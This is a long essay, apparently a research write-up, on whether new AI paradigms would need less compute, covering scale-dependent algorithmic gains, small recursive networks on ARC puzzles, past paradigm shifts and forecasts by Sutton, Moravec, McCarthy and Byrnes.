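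In mathematics, the symbolic part is often a proof checker. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that experts translated the non-geometry problems from the 2024 IMO into Lean by hand. A model still has to find the proof, and the checker gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward, which makes it worthwhile to use more training compute on further attempts.

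A solver can reduce inference compute if it replaces a long chain of reasoning by the LLM. In the Tufts study, GPT-5 took an average of 63 seconds to plan a Tower of Hanoi game, and 16% of its plans were invalid. The forklift's conventional planner found a correct sequence of eight actions in under a second. However, *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, notes that connecting an LLM to a symbolic planner can delay the robot because the search is slow.

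Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March 2026, is building a hybrid of this kind. Cao thinks people form new ideas by constantly revising a graph of concepts, and he wants a symbolic procedure that lets an AI do the same after training. The company's early demonstration was a design for a strong, flexible and lightweight sheet modelled on the scales of a butterfly's wing. The publication Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, and got a similar design that looked passable to its journalists, who have no training in engineering.

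## Do savings on small problems carry over to large ones?

Most of the savings measured so far come from small tests. LeWorldModel learned four simulated tasks, and the Tufts controller played the Tower of Hanoi with three or four blocks. A general AI would have to do far more, and a method that needs a hundredth of the compute on a small task may not save as much on a large one. The best evidence comes from language models, because researchers have compared old and new designs at several sizes.

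### A gain that depends on scale

So far the compute-equivalent gain has been a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function. If the old method uses compute C, the new method gets the same result with

C / f(C)

where f(C) is the gain at that scale. If f(C) is below 1, the new method needs more compute than the old one.

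A language model's prediction error usually falls as a power of its training compute, towards a floor that no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose two methods have these errors above the floor:

method A: error = 100 × C^(−0.1)

method B: error = 10 × C^(−0.05)

At 10^16 FLOP, A's error is 2.5 and B's is 1.6, so B is better. At 10^20 FLOP, both have an error of 1. At 10^24 FLOP, A's error is 0.40 and B's is 0.63, so A is better. The curves cross because each hundredfold increase in compute cuts A's error by 37% and B's by 21%.

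Converted into compute, these modest differences in error become enormous.

| Compute used by the old method (FLOP) | Gain if B replaces A | Gain if A replaces B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10^18 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10^20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 0.0001 | 100 |

Someone who tested B only at 10^16 FLOP could correctly report that it needs 10,000 times less compute than A, even though it needs 10,000 times more at 10^24 FLOP.

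### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a well-known estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models and concluded that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill (2025) has since argued that the true figure may be about a tenth of that, because models trained with more compute also tended to use more efficient methods.

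The MIT team first took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. A better way of rescaling the signals between layers had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a better way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula that determines each unit's output) by 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

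These gains overlapped. If the separate gains from the four improvements that distinguish a modern transformer from an early one are multiplied together, they should have saved a factor of 3.55, but the measured saving was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than a real Model T and make the modern engine seem more important than it is. Even including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the total gain at this small scale was 7.9-fold. Together, the changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale gave a less than tenfold gain.

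That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. These curves fitted the results:

transformer: error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

To reach an error of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The curves imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Extended to lower compute, the curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, well below the range of the experiment, and the LSTM would be the better choice below that point.

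An early-style transformer, without the later improvements, had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089 against 0.093), so those improvements seem to give about the same gain at every scale.

The savings from one other change depended on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute for a bigger network. In 2022, the DeepMind team behind a model called Chinchilla found that developers should increase network size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. By the MIT team's formula, the two recipes work equally well at around 10^19 FLOP, so the difference would have been hard to detect in small experiments. At 10^26 FLOP, the older recipe would need around 100 times as much compute as the newer one to perform equally well.

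Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 recipe | 352 |
| 2020 recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 between their total and the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better training data and errors in the extrapolation might each explain some of the gap.

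The result also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The first two rows multiply to about 1,300, which means an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a transformer trained on 1.3×10^22 FLOP. If the LSTM is trained on 1.3×10^22 FLOP instead, the fitted curves imply that a transformer could match it with only a few hundred times less compute, because the LSTM's result is easier to match.

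The team estimates that a decade of better algorithms gave roughly a 20-fold improvement for someone with only 10^16 FLOP of compute. That is less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to chips over ten years.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 2023 figure is an extrapolation four to five orders of magnitude beyond anything the team trained, so a small error in the slopes would change it greatly. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

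The LSTM curve is the weaker of the two. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. The study also measured only prediction error in pretraining, ran no experiments on data quality, and left out reinforcement learning.

Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than the study assumes. The largest gain that the study treats as independent of scale is a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The study took that figure from earlier work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one paper that puts the gain at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. Both papers found that the gain grows with compute, though they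 disagree about its size.

A separate team at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), they tested three improvements on a language model with 165 million parameters and found a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. They estimated that the transformer itself gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, based on published work rather than their own experiments.

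The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year, even if nobody improves the design. The same series shows no improvement over time when the baseline is an ordinary transformer and the mixture-of-experts gain is a constant factor of two. So part of the fall in compute seen in historical data may come from one old discovery, the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew as compute budgets increased.

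### Tiny networks on ARC puzzles

The most widely discussed recent case for small systems comes from Chollet's ARC puzzles. The static puzzles have two versions, ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025.

In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. Two small networks, one updating quickly and the other slowly, work together on a puzzle and produce an answer. The model then feeds its work back into itself and revises the answer, up to 16 times.

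*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises a set of working notes and then the answer. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, trains a new, even smaller network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, using only that puzzle. Training favours the shortest description of the examples.

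Work on small systems continued in 2026. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) replaced TRM's two kinds of internal state with one and called the result STRM. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) used a small, ordinary transformer. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) introduced AlexNot, which searches for short programs instead of using a neural network.

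The table gives scores on the public evaluation puzzles.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reported compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | About $1.50 to $1.70 per puzzle, including training |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | About 3 days on four H100s |
| CompressARC | 76,000 per puzzle | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070 |
| Vakde's transformer | Not given | 44% | 7% | 1.5 hours on one RTX 5090 |
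| STRM | About 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% | As many passes over the data as TRM |
| AlexNot | None | Not given | 13.3% | 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle |

These results were striking in 2025 because they beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM vastly larger than TRM, which scored 37.0% and 4.9%. But xAI's Grok 4 was already well ahead of the small networks, at 66.7% and 16.0%.

### What produced the scores

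ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC contests, tested HRM on hidden puzzles. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which the foundation called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation did not consider meaningful progress (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*).

The foundation then changed HRM one part at a time. Replacing the two brain-inspired networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered its score by only about five percentage points. Repeatedly revising an answer mattered much more. Training with one round of revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

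Most of HRM's performance came from training on the solved examples in the test puzzles, though not on the answers it had to find. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training set, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a label that it learns in training, so this version can't attempt a new puzzle without more training, as an LLM can.

Vakde's result supports the view that the recursive design is not essential. His transformer, which also trained on the examples from the test puzzles, matched TRM's score in 1.5 GPU-hours, while TRM took nearly 290 on faster chips. The most conventional of these neural systems therefore used the least compute. Even HRM, TRM and CompressARC learn by gradient descent, so they are new designs within deep learning rather than a new paradigm.

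### Small networks can use a lot of compute

A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. If TRM's four H100s had each run at their full 10^15 FLOP/s for three days, training would have taken about 10^21 FLOP. That is about 1/300 of GPT-3's training compute, although GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many parameters. Training a network of TRM's size on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take about 6×10^15 FLOP, so TRM may have used as much as 170,000 times the usual amount.

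Running TRM also takes more compute than its small size suggests. For each puzzle, TRM revises its answer up to 16 times, with 21 passes through the network each time. It repeats this for 1,000 rotated, recoloured or shifted versions of the puzzle and chooses the most common answer. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each of the 900 squares in the largest grids, this comes to about 4×10^15 FLOP. An LLM with 100 billion parameters could generate about 20,000 tokens with the same compute. ARC Prize (2025) reports that two versions of Gemini 3 used 96 and 138,000 reasoning tokens on the same puzzle, so TRM's inference compute is within the normal range for an LLM.

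CompressARC uses still more compute. Its twenty minutes on a gaming card that does just under 10^14 FLOP/s take up to 10^17 FLOP, enough for the same LLM to generate half a million tokens, but it needs no earlier training.

HRM cost $1.68 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2 and solved 2%. Later that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. HRM's price includes its training, whereas an LLM's price reflects only a small share of a training run that serves millions of other users. The real saving in these systems is in pretraining, and it benefits only someone who wants to solve ARC puzzles and nothing else.

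### What happened to ARC in 2026

Small recursive networks have improved, but slowly on the harder puzzles. STRM gained half a point over TRM on ARC-AGI-2. Glass and colleagues cite a larger related model, the Universal Reasoning Model, that reached 16.0% with twice as many layers and twice as many passes through the data.

The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). At least one of the top-ranked systems was built around an LLM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that was compressed to fit the contest's hardware (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). Several copies of the model write and test programs that might solve each puzzle. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running for 12 hours on four modest GPUs. If that time covered all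 240 contest puzzles, it used about 12 GPU-minutes per puzzle. CompressARC takes 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming card and solves a fifth of the easier set.

The comparison makes LLMs look somewhat better than they are. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour codes without being told them, which suggests that its training data contained many ARC puzzles. Still, a family of methods that outperformed some LLMs in 2025 was far behind LLMs a year later.

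The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Frieder's compressed model scored 75.56% in the contest, running for nine hours on one workstation card. The test conditions differed, but it seems that much of the compute in the September test was unnecessary and that developers could remove it without giving up LLMs.

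### Systems without gradient descent

AlexNot is a better test of a different paradigm because it doesn't use gradient descent. It costs only $0.000035 per puzzle to run, but it relies on human work, since Case and Danger gave it hand-written pattern-matchers for the kinds of shapes and relations that appear in ARC. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either scored alone.

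Monty and AXIOM also learn without gradient descent. Monty, which began at the company Numenta, recognises household objects by moving a sensor over them and building a separate model of each one. AXIOM, from the company VERSES, learns simple video games within 10,000 actions by tracking objects and how they interact. In tests published in 2025, both projects reported using less computation than deep-learning systems. These savings are real, but the tasks were narrow. The tests didn't cover language or mathematics, and they don't show how the savings would change if the systems had to learn a much wider range of things.

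### Reading a small test

Suppose a new method needs 1,000 times less compute to match a transformer trained on 10^18 FLOP, but improves with extra compute only as fast as an LSTM does. Based on the exponents from the LSTM study, its advantage shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, and disappears before the transformer's compute reaches 10^26 FLOP. A thousandfold saving in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence of any saving at the scale of today's leading models.

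Some techniques that help at small scale have stopped helping at larger scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering poor text out of the training data helped when compute was limited but became harmful as compute grew, until the best choice was not to filter at all.

A promising method can also look poor at small scale. Suppose one needs ten times as much compute as a transformer at 10^18 FLOP, but its scaling exponent improves on the transformer's by the same proportion as the transformer's improves on the LSTM's. It would catch up at about 4×10^21 FLOP, and at 10^26 it would need 17 times less compute. A laboratory that tested it only at 10^18 FLOP would probably drop it. Josephson gives the milder example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem,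 so its value became clear only later.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI progress, doubts that this is such an obstacle. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s. Davidson's argument is strongest when researchers test a method at several sizes, because they can't extrapolate a trend from a single result.

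Few of the alternatives to LLMs have been through such a test. RoboJEPA has a scaling curve, but there is no LLM curve for the same task to compare it with. For TRM, Jolicoeur-Martineau found that doubling the number of layers lowered accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because there was too little training data. She says that scaling laws for these networks are still needed. Measuring the slope of a scaling curve doesn't have to take much compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a type of GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

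## What happened to compute in earlier paradigm changes?

AI researchers have replaced their main methods several times since the 1950s. A new method usually needs less compute to match the old method's best result, but developers usually put more compute into the leading systems they build with it. A forecast that AI will need a thousand times less compute could therefore be right about the compute needed to match today's best results but wrong about the compute that leading systems will use.

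### Image recognition, Go and chess

AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, started the present wave of interest in deep learning. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much training compute later networks needed to match it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. By 2019 a network called EfficientNet could match that accuracy with 44 times less compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as much calculation on each pass. AlexNet was almost at full accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping its training there would reduce the gain from 44 times to 30 times.

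Despite this saving, the compute in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Efficiency improved 25-fold over the same period, so Hernandez and Brown multiply the two and estimate that the largest experiments in 2018 had 7.5 million times as much "effective compute" as those in 2012. Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed to get the same results with 2012 methods.

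The 44-fold gain came from improvements within deep learning. The paradigm change was the earlier move from hand-designed image features to AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown don't estimate the gain from that move, because nobody had scaled the older methods up to AlexNet's accuracy. They suspect that gains of this kind are much larger. For example, they think DQN, the Atari agent, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

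DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after eight hours of training. But it generated its practice games on 5,000 specialised chips, and the same work would have taken one chip four and a half years. DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for 100 times as long.

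These systems were also far bigger than earlier game-playing machines. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimate in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. This rough figure is based on AlphaGo having 75 times as many processors, each 100 times better.

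In chess, the change to neural networks may have increased the compute needed. Stockfish, the best program of 2016, judged positions by features that grandmasters had designed and programmers had tuned. AlphaZero surpassed it after four hours of training on 5,000 chips, largely replacing human knowledge with compute. During play, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, but AlphaZero ran each position through a deep network, so it didn't necessarily do fewer operations. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a study of chess programs on old computers, finds that neural-network programs adapt less well to slow hardware than classical ones, so the older paradigm was still the better choice for someone with very little compute.

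### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known explanation of this record is in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argues that general methods that use computation have ultimately beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, and by a large margin. His reason is that the price of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were fixed, building in what people know about a problem would be one of the few ways to improve. Doing so helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes it.

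Sutton gives four examples. Deep Blue won at chess by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people play. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, once programs combined it with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the statistical models with still more computation. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

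In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to learn to structure its reasoning and check its own work, while a model with a trillion parameters learned to do both without it.

Sutton's argument counts much more against neurosymbolic systems with hand-written symbols and rules than against Byrnes, who expects a general learning algorithm. Sutton himself wants AI that "can discover like we can". But if Byrnes's algorithm improves with more compute, Sutton's argument implies that the leading versions will use a great deal of it.

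The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, where he argues that deep learning still relies on human design, but in a different place. The networks that succeeded at labelling images were convolutional, meaning that people designed them to apply the same small detectors across the whole picture, so they can recognise an object wherever it appears. Brooks thinks that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the network's design and label its training data, and he wants any comparison of methods to count this work.

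Sutton accepts that modern vision networks have convolution built in, so the two disagree mainly about how much built-in structure is useful. AlphaZero provides some evidence for each view. It kept a kind of network that suits the Go board, but it didn't use the board's symmetry. AlphaGo Zero had exploited this symmetry, which allows a Go position to be rotated or reflected in eight ways without changing its value. AlphaZero ignored it because it also played chess, which has no such symmetry, and still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

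Some built-in knowledge keeps its value as systems grow. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its physics, and networks with this kind of symmetry built in kept their advantage at larger scales. This symmetry holds exactly, whereas most of the knowledge in Sutton's examples consisted of people's approximate ideas of how to solve a problem. A new paradigm could therefore save compute permanently if it built in something both true and general, such as the right learning rule.

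Another objection is that the winners may not have been the best ideas. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, while a better one looks like a failure. GPUs suit today's neural networks far better than the sparse, brain-like circuits that Cannell considered. We can't tell from the record how much compute such circuits would have needed on chips designed for them.

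### Where the savings went

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese LLM released in December 2024, looked like evidence that AI would soon need fewer chips. Josephson compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama's took about 31 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek reduced the compute it needed partly with a mixture-of-experts design and partly with less precise arithmetic.

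The largest training runs kept growing. DeepSeek's run would have used only about 10^25 FLOP even if all its chips had sustained 10^15 FLOP/s. Grok 4 used about 50 times that much in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly 100 times that much in 2026. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute also nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in a passage that Josephson quotes. Because a more intelligent system is so valuable, "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". A developer that finds a tenfold saving can match its last system for a tenth of the cost or build a better one for the same cost. If it chooses the cheaper system while its competitors build better ones, it will lose customers.

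The improvement from extra computing power varies by field. Thompson and colleagues find that ten times more computing power goes with 242 more points of Elo, the standard rating of chess strength, and that it cuts the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. Each further equal gain takes another tenfold increase, so people who want steady progress can use up almost any computing power they save.

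Compute use doesn't have to keep growing forever. Thompson and colleagues note that the cost of the computers used for chess has fallen since 1997, when machines overtook the world champion. Much stronger play was still possible, but there was less reason to pay for it. Anthropic's 2026 models may be an early sign of a limit on the size of single LLM training runs too, but smaller training runs don't mean that a company is using less compute in total.

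### How fast have LLMs become cheaper?

LLM training costs are another measure of what happens within a paradigm, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project could train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less, using eight H100s for three hours.

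In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) makes a rough guess at how this might break down into factors, to check that the total is consistent with his view of LLM progress.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Does it reduce the number of FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Yes |
| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5 | No |
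| Better training text | 8 | Yes |
| All together | 600 | 40-fold |

From GPT-2 to nanochat, compute fell only about 40-fold on Byrnes's figures, or by a factor of 1.7 a year, and most of that fall came from better training text. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational material, which suits a test of knowledge and reasoning.

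Byrnes uses this breakdown to argue that deep learning's algorithms have improved much less than people think. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe for sizing networks, he thinks better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He attributes Epoch AI's earlier estimate, that the compute needed halves every eight months, mainly to the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs at larger scales. He also disputes Amodei's guess of about a fourfold gain a year, which he thinks would imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years.

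Part of the gap may come from double counting. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and utilization drops to 40% because the chips spend more time communicating. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. If the company counts this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and the new chips as growth in compute, it counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes admits that he has no experience training LLMs and that Amodei knows far more about it, so his explanation of Amodei's number is speculative.

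Comparing newer models with older ones of similar ability gives much higher estimates. One contested calculation covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a combined set of benchmarks, it measures how fast the lowest training compute used to reach that level fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. At those rates, the compute needed to match a given model would fall a thousandfold in about 20 to 30 months, with no change of paradigm.

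The estimates for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, because some rest on only two or three models. One critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Excluding both models reduced the weighted average to 44-fold but didn't change the median, and the critic withdrew that objection. But newer models may do better partly because developers tune them to the benchmarks, and the calculation leaves out the extra inference compute that reasoning models use.

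Even if the estimate is right, it measures how fast developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, and they know that the goal is possible. Developers working on a new ability have neither advantage, so the compute it needs may fall much more slowly. Epoch AI also notes that its own best guess, a tenfold improvement each year, would imply a millionfold improvement over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' algorithms are not very different. It thinks better data explains much of the gain, but is not sure that the figures are consistent.

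### Was the hardware already good enough?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed for decades that computers were already fast enough for general intelligence. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that whenever a computer needed a lot of computation to match a person at a task, its programmers didn't understand how the task worked. He expected better understanding to produce human-level chess programs that did far less computation.

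McCarthy was largely right about chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* finds that a version of Stockfish from around 2020, running on a 486 PC from 1994, would play at the level Deep Blue needed to beat Kasparov. The hardware for a world-class chess program was therefore on people's desks three years before Deep Blue's victory, but the software that demonstrates this came a quarter of a century later. Stockfish is still a search program, though, rather than the imitation of human thinking that McCarthy had in mind.

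McCarthy was less accurate about Go. He called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and thought they needed to divide a position into parts and analyse each one, as people do. Nine years later AlphaGo beat a top professional by combining trained neural networks with search, using far more computing power than Deep Blue.

His broader claim about general intelligence remains untested, since nobody has built a general AI that would run on a computer from 1977. A claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, is also untested. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got general AI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thought this might take a hundred or a thousand years. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on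 a 286, an Intel chip from 1982.

Byrnes knows of no written justification for either figure. He finds it plausible that the 286 chip is too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of live video. He also doubts that its 16 megabytes of memory could hold enough knowledge. The chess result shows that a computer from the mid-1990s can do much more than programmers of the time achieved with it, but chess needs little knowledge of the world.

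Vicarious, a Californian startup, made a narrower, testable claim. It reported in the journal *Science* in 2017 that its brain-inspired vision system beat deep neural networks at reading text in photographs after training on 300 times less data. The system could also solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out automated programs. It saved data on a limited task, but developers of general vision systems stayed with deep learning. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, bought Vicarious in 2022.

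The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the computing power to match the human brain in the 2020s. He explains his estimate in a chapter of his book from the same year. The retina seems to detect edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions a second.

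Moravec's hardware forecast was very good. His estimate of the brain's computing power is close to Byrnes's upper bound, and the RTX 4090, released in 2022, nearly reaches it. Grace (2015) checked his extrapolation halfway through the forecast period and found that computing prices were close to his projection. But the leading AI systems of the 2020s train on many thousands of GPUs, not on cheap machines, so a computer as powerful as a brain was not enough to produce an AI as able as a person.

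Moravec also claimed that hardware sets the pace of AI progress. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because the work needed fast computers. These researchers chose problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, where faster chips might not help. Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He believed most intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge.

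LLMs have since supported Moravec on this point, because developers turned compute into knowledge by training networks on enormous amounts of text. The record in games also fits his view. Thompson and colleagues find that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs and 49% in Go. However, these figures probably overstate hardware's contribution, since software improved over the same years, enough that Stockfish can match Deep Blue on a 1994 PC.

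People who said that old hardware was enough were therefore right about what was possible in chess, but their claim was a poor guide to which systems would succeed first. Moravec's method gave better predictions of when AI would advance, but far too low an estimate of how much hardware the leading systems would use.

### What can a handful of cases show?

In all four of Sutton's fields, the winning method used more compute than the one it replaced, but four is a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from a few trials, puts the chance of another success after four out of four at 5/6. By this rule, there is a one in six chance that the next winning method will use less compute than the one it replaces.

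Even 5/6 is probably too high, because the formula assumes the cases are independent. Researchers in all four fields worked in the same decades, bought the same kinds of chips and benefited from the same fall in prices. If Hooker is right, their choice of chips also helped determine which ideas succeeded.

Whether the pattern continues depends more on its cause than on the number of past cases. Leading systems used more compute because compute got cheaper or budgets grew, and because adding compute kept improving results. Brooks warned in 2019 that chips were improving more slowly, but growing budgets have since kept training compute rising about fivefold a year. The pattern would break if a new kind of AI stopped benefiting from more compute while still small, or if it became so good that few customers would pay for further improvement, as happened in chess.

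The record provides much less evidence about how small the first measure could become. Byrnes claims a compute saving of about 50,000-fold relative to the largest training run of 2026. That is far more than the 44-fold gain in image recognition, and more than the roughly 1,300-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for transformers over LSTMs. Both are gains within deep learning, where researchers could rerun the old method and compare. Nobody has measured the saving from the move from hand-designed features to deep learning, which is closer to the change Byrnes expects.

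## If a much cheaper approach exists, why has it not been found, and when might it be?

If a far more powerful paradigm existed, someone would probably have found it already, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on research and anyone who discovered how to build general AI on a few GPUs could make a fortune. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long argued that AI will improve gradually.

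Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made a stronger version of this argument in a reply to Byrnes. He argued that someone should find a cruder method before anyone finds the complete one. The cruder method might need far more compute than the brain, but it would already do some tasks better than people, and developers could combine it with LLMs. If Greenblatt is right, the lack of any such system in 2026 suggests that the complete method isn't close. A commenter in the same discussion argued that the brain's method probably consists of many parts that help on their own, because natural selection works in small steps and each step has to be useful. Researchers should therefore be able to find the parts one at a time.

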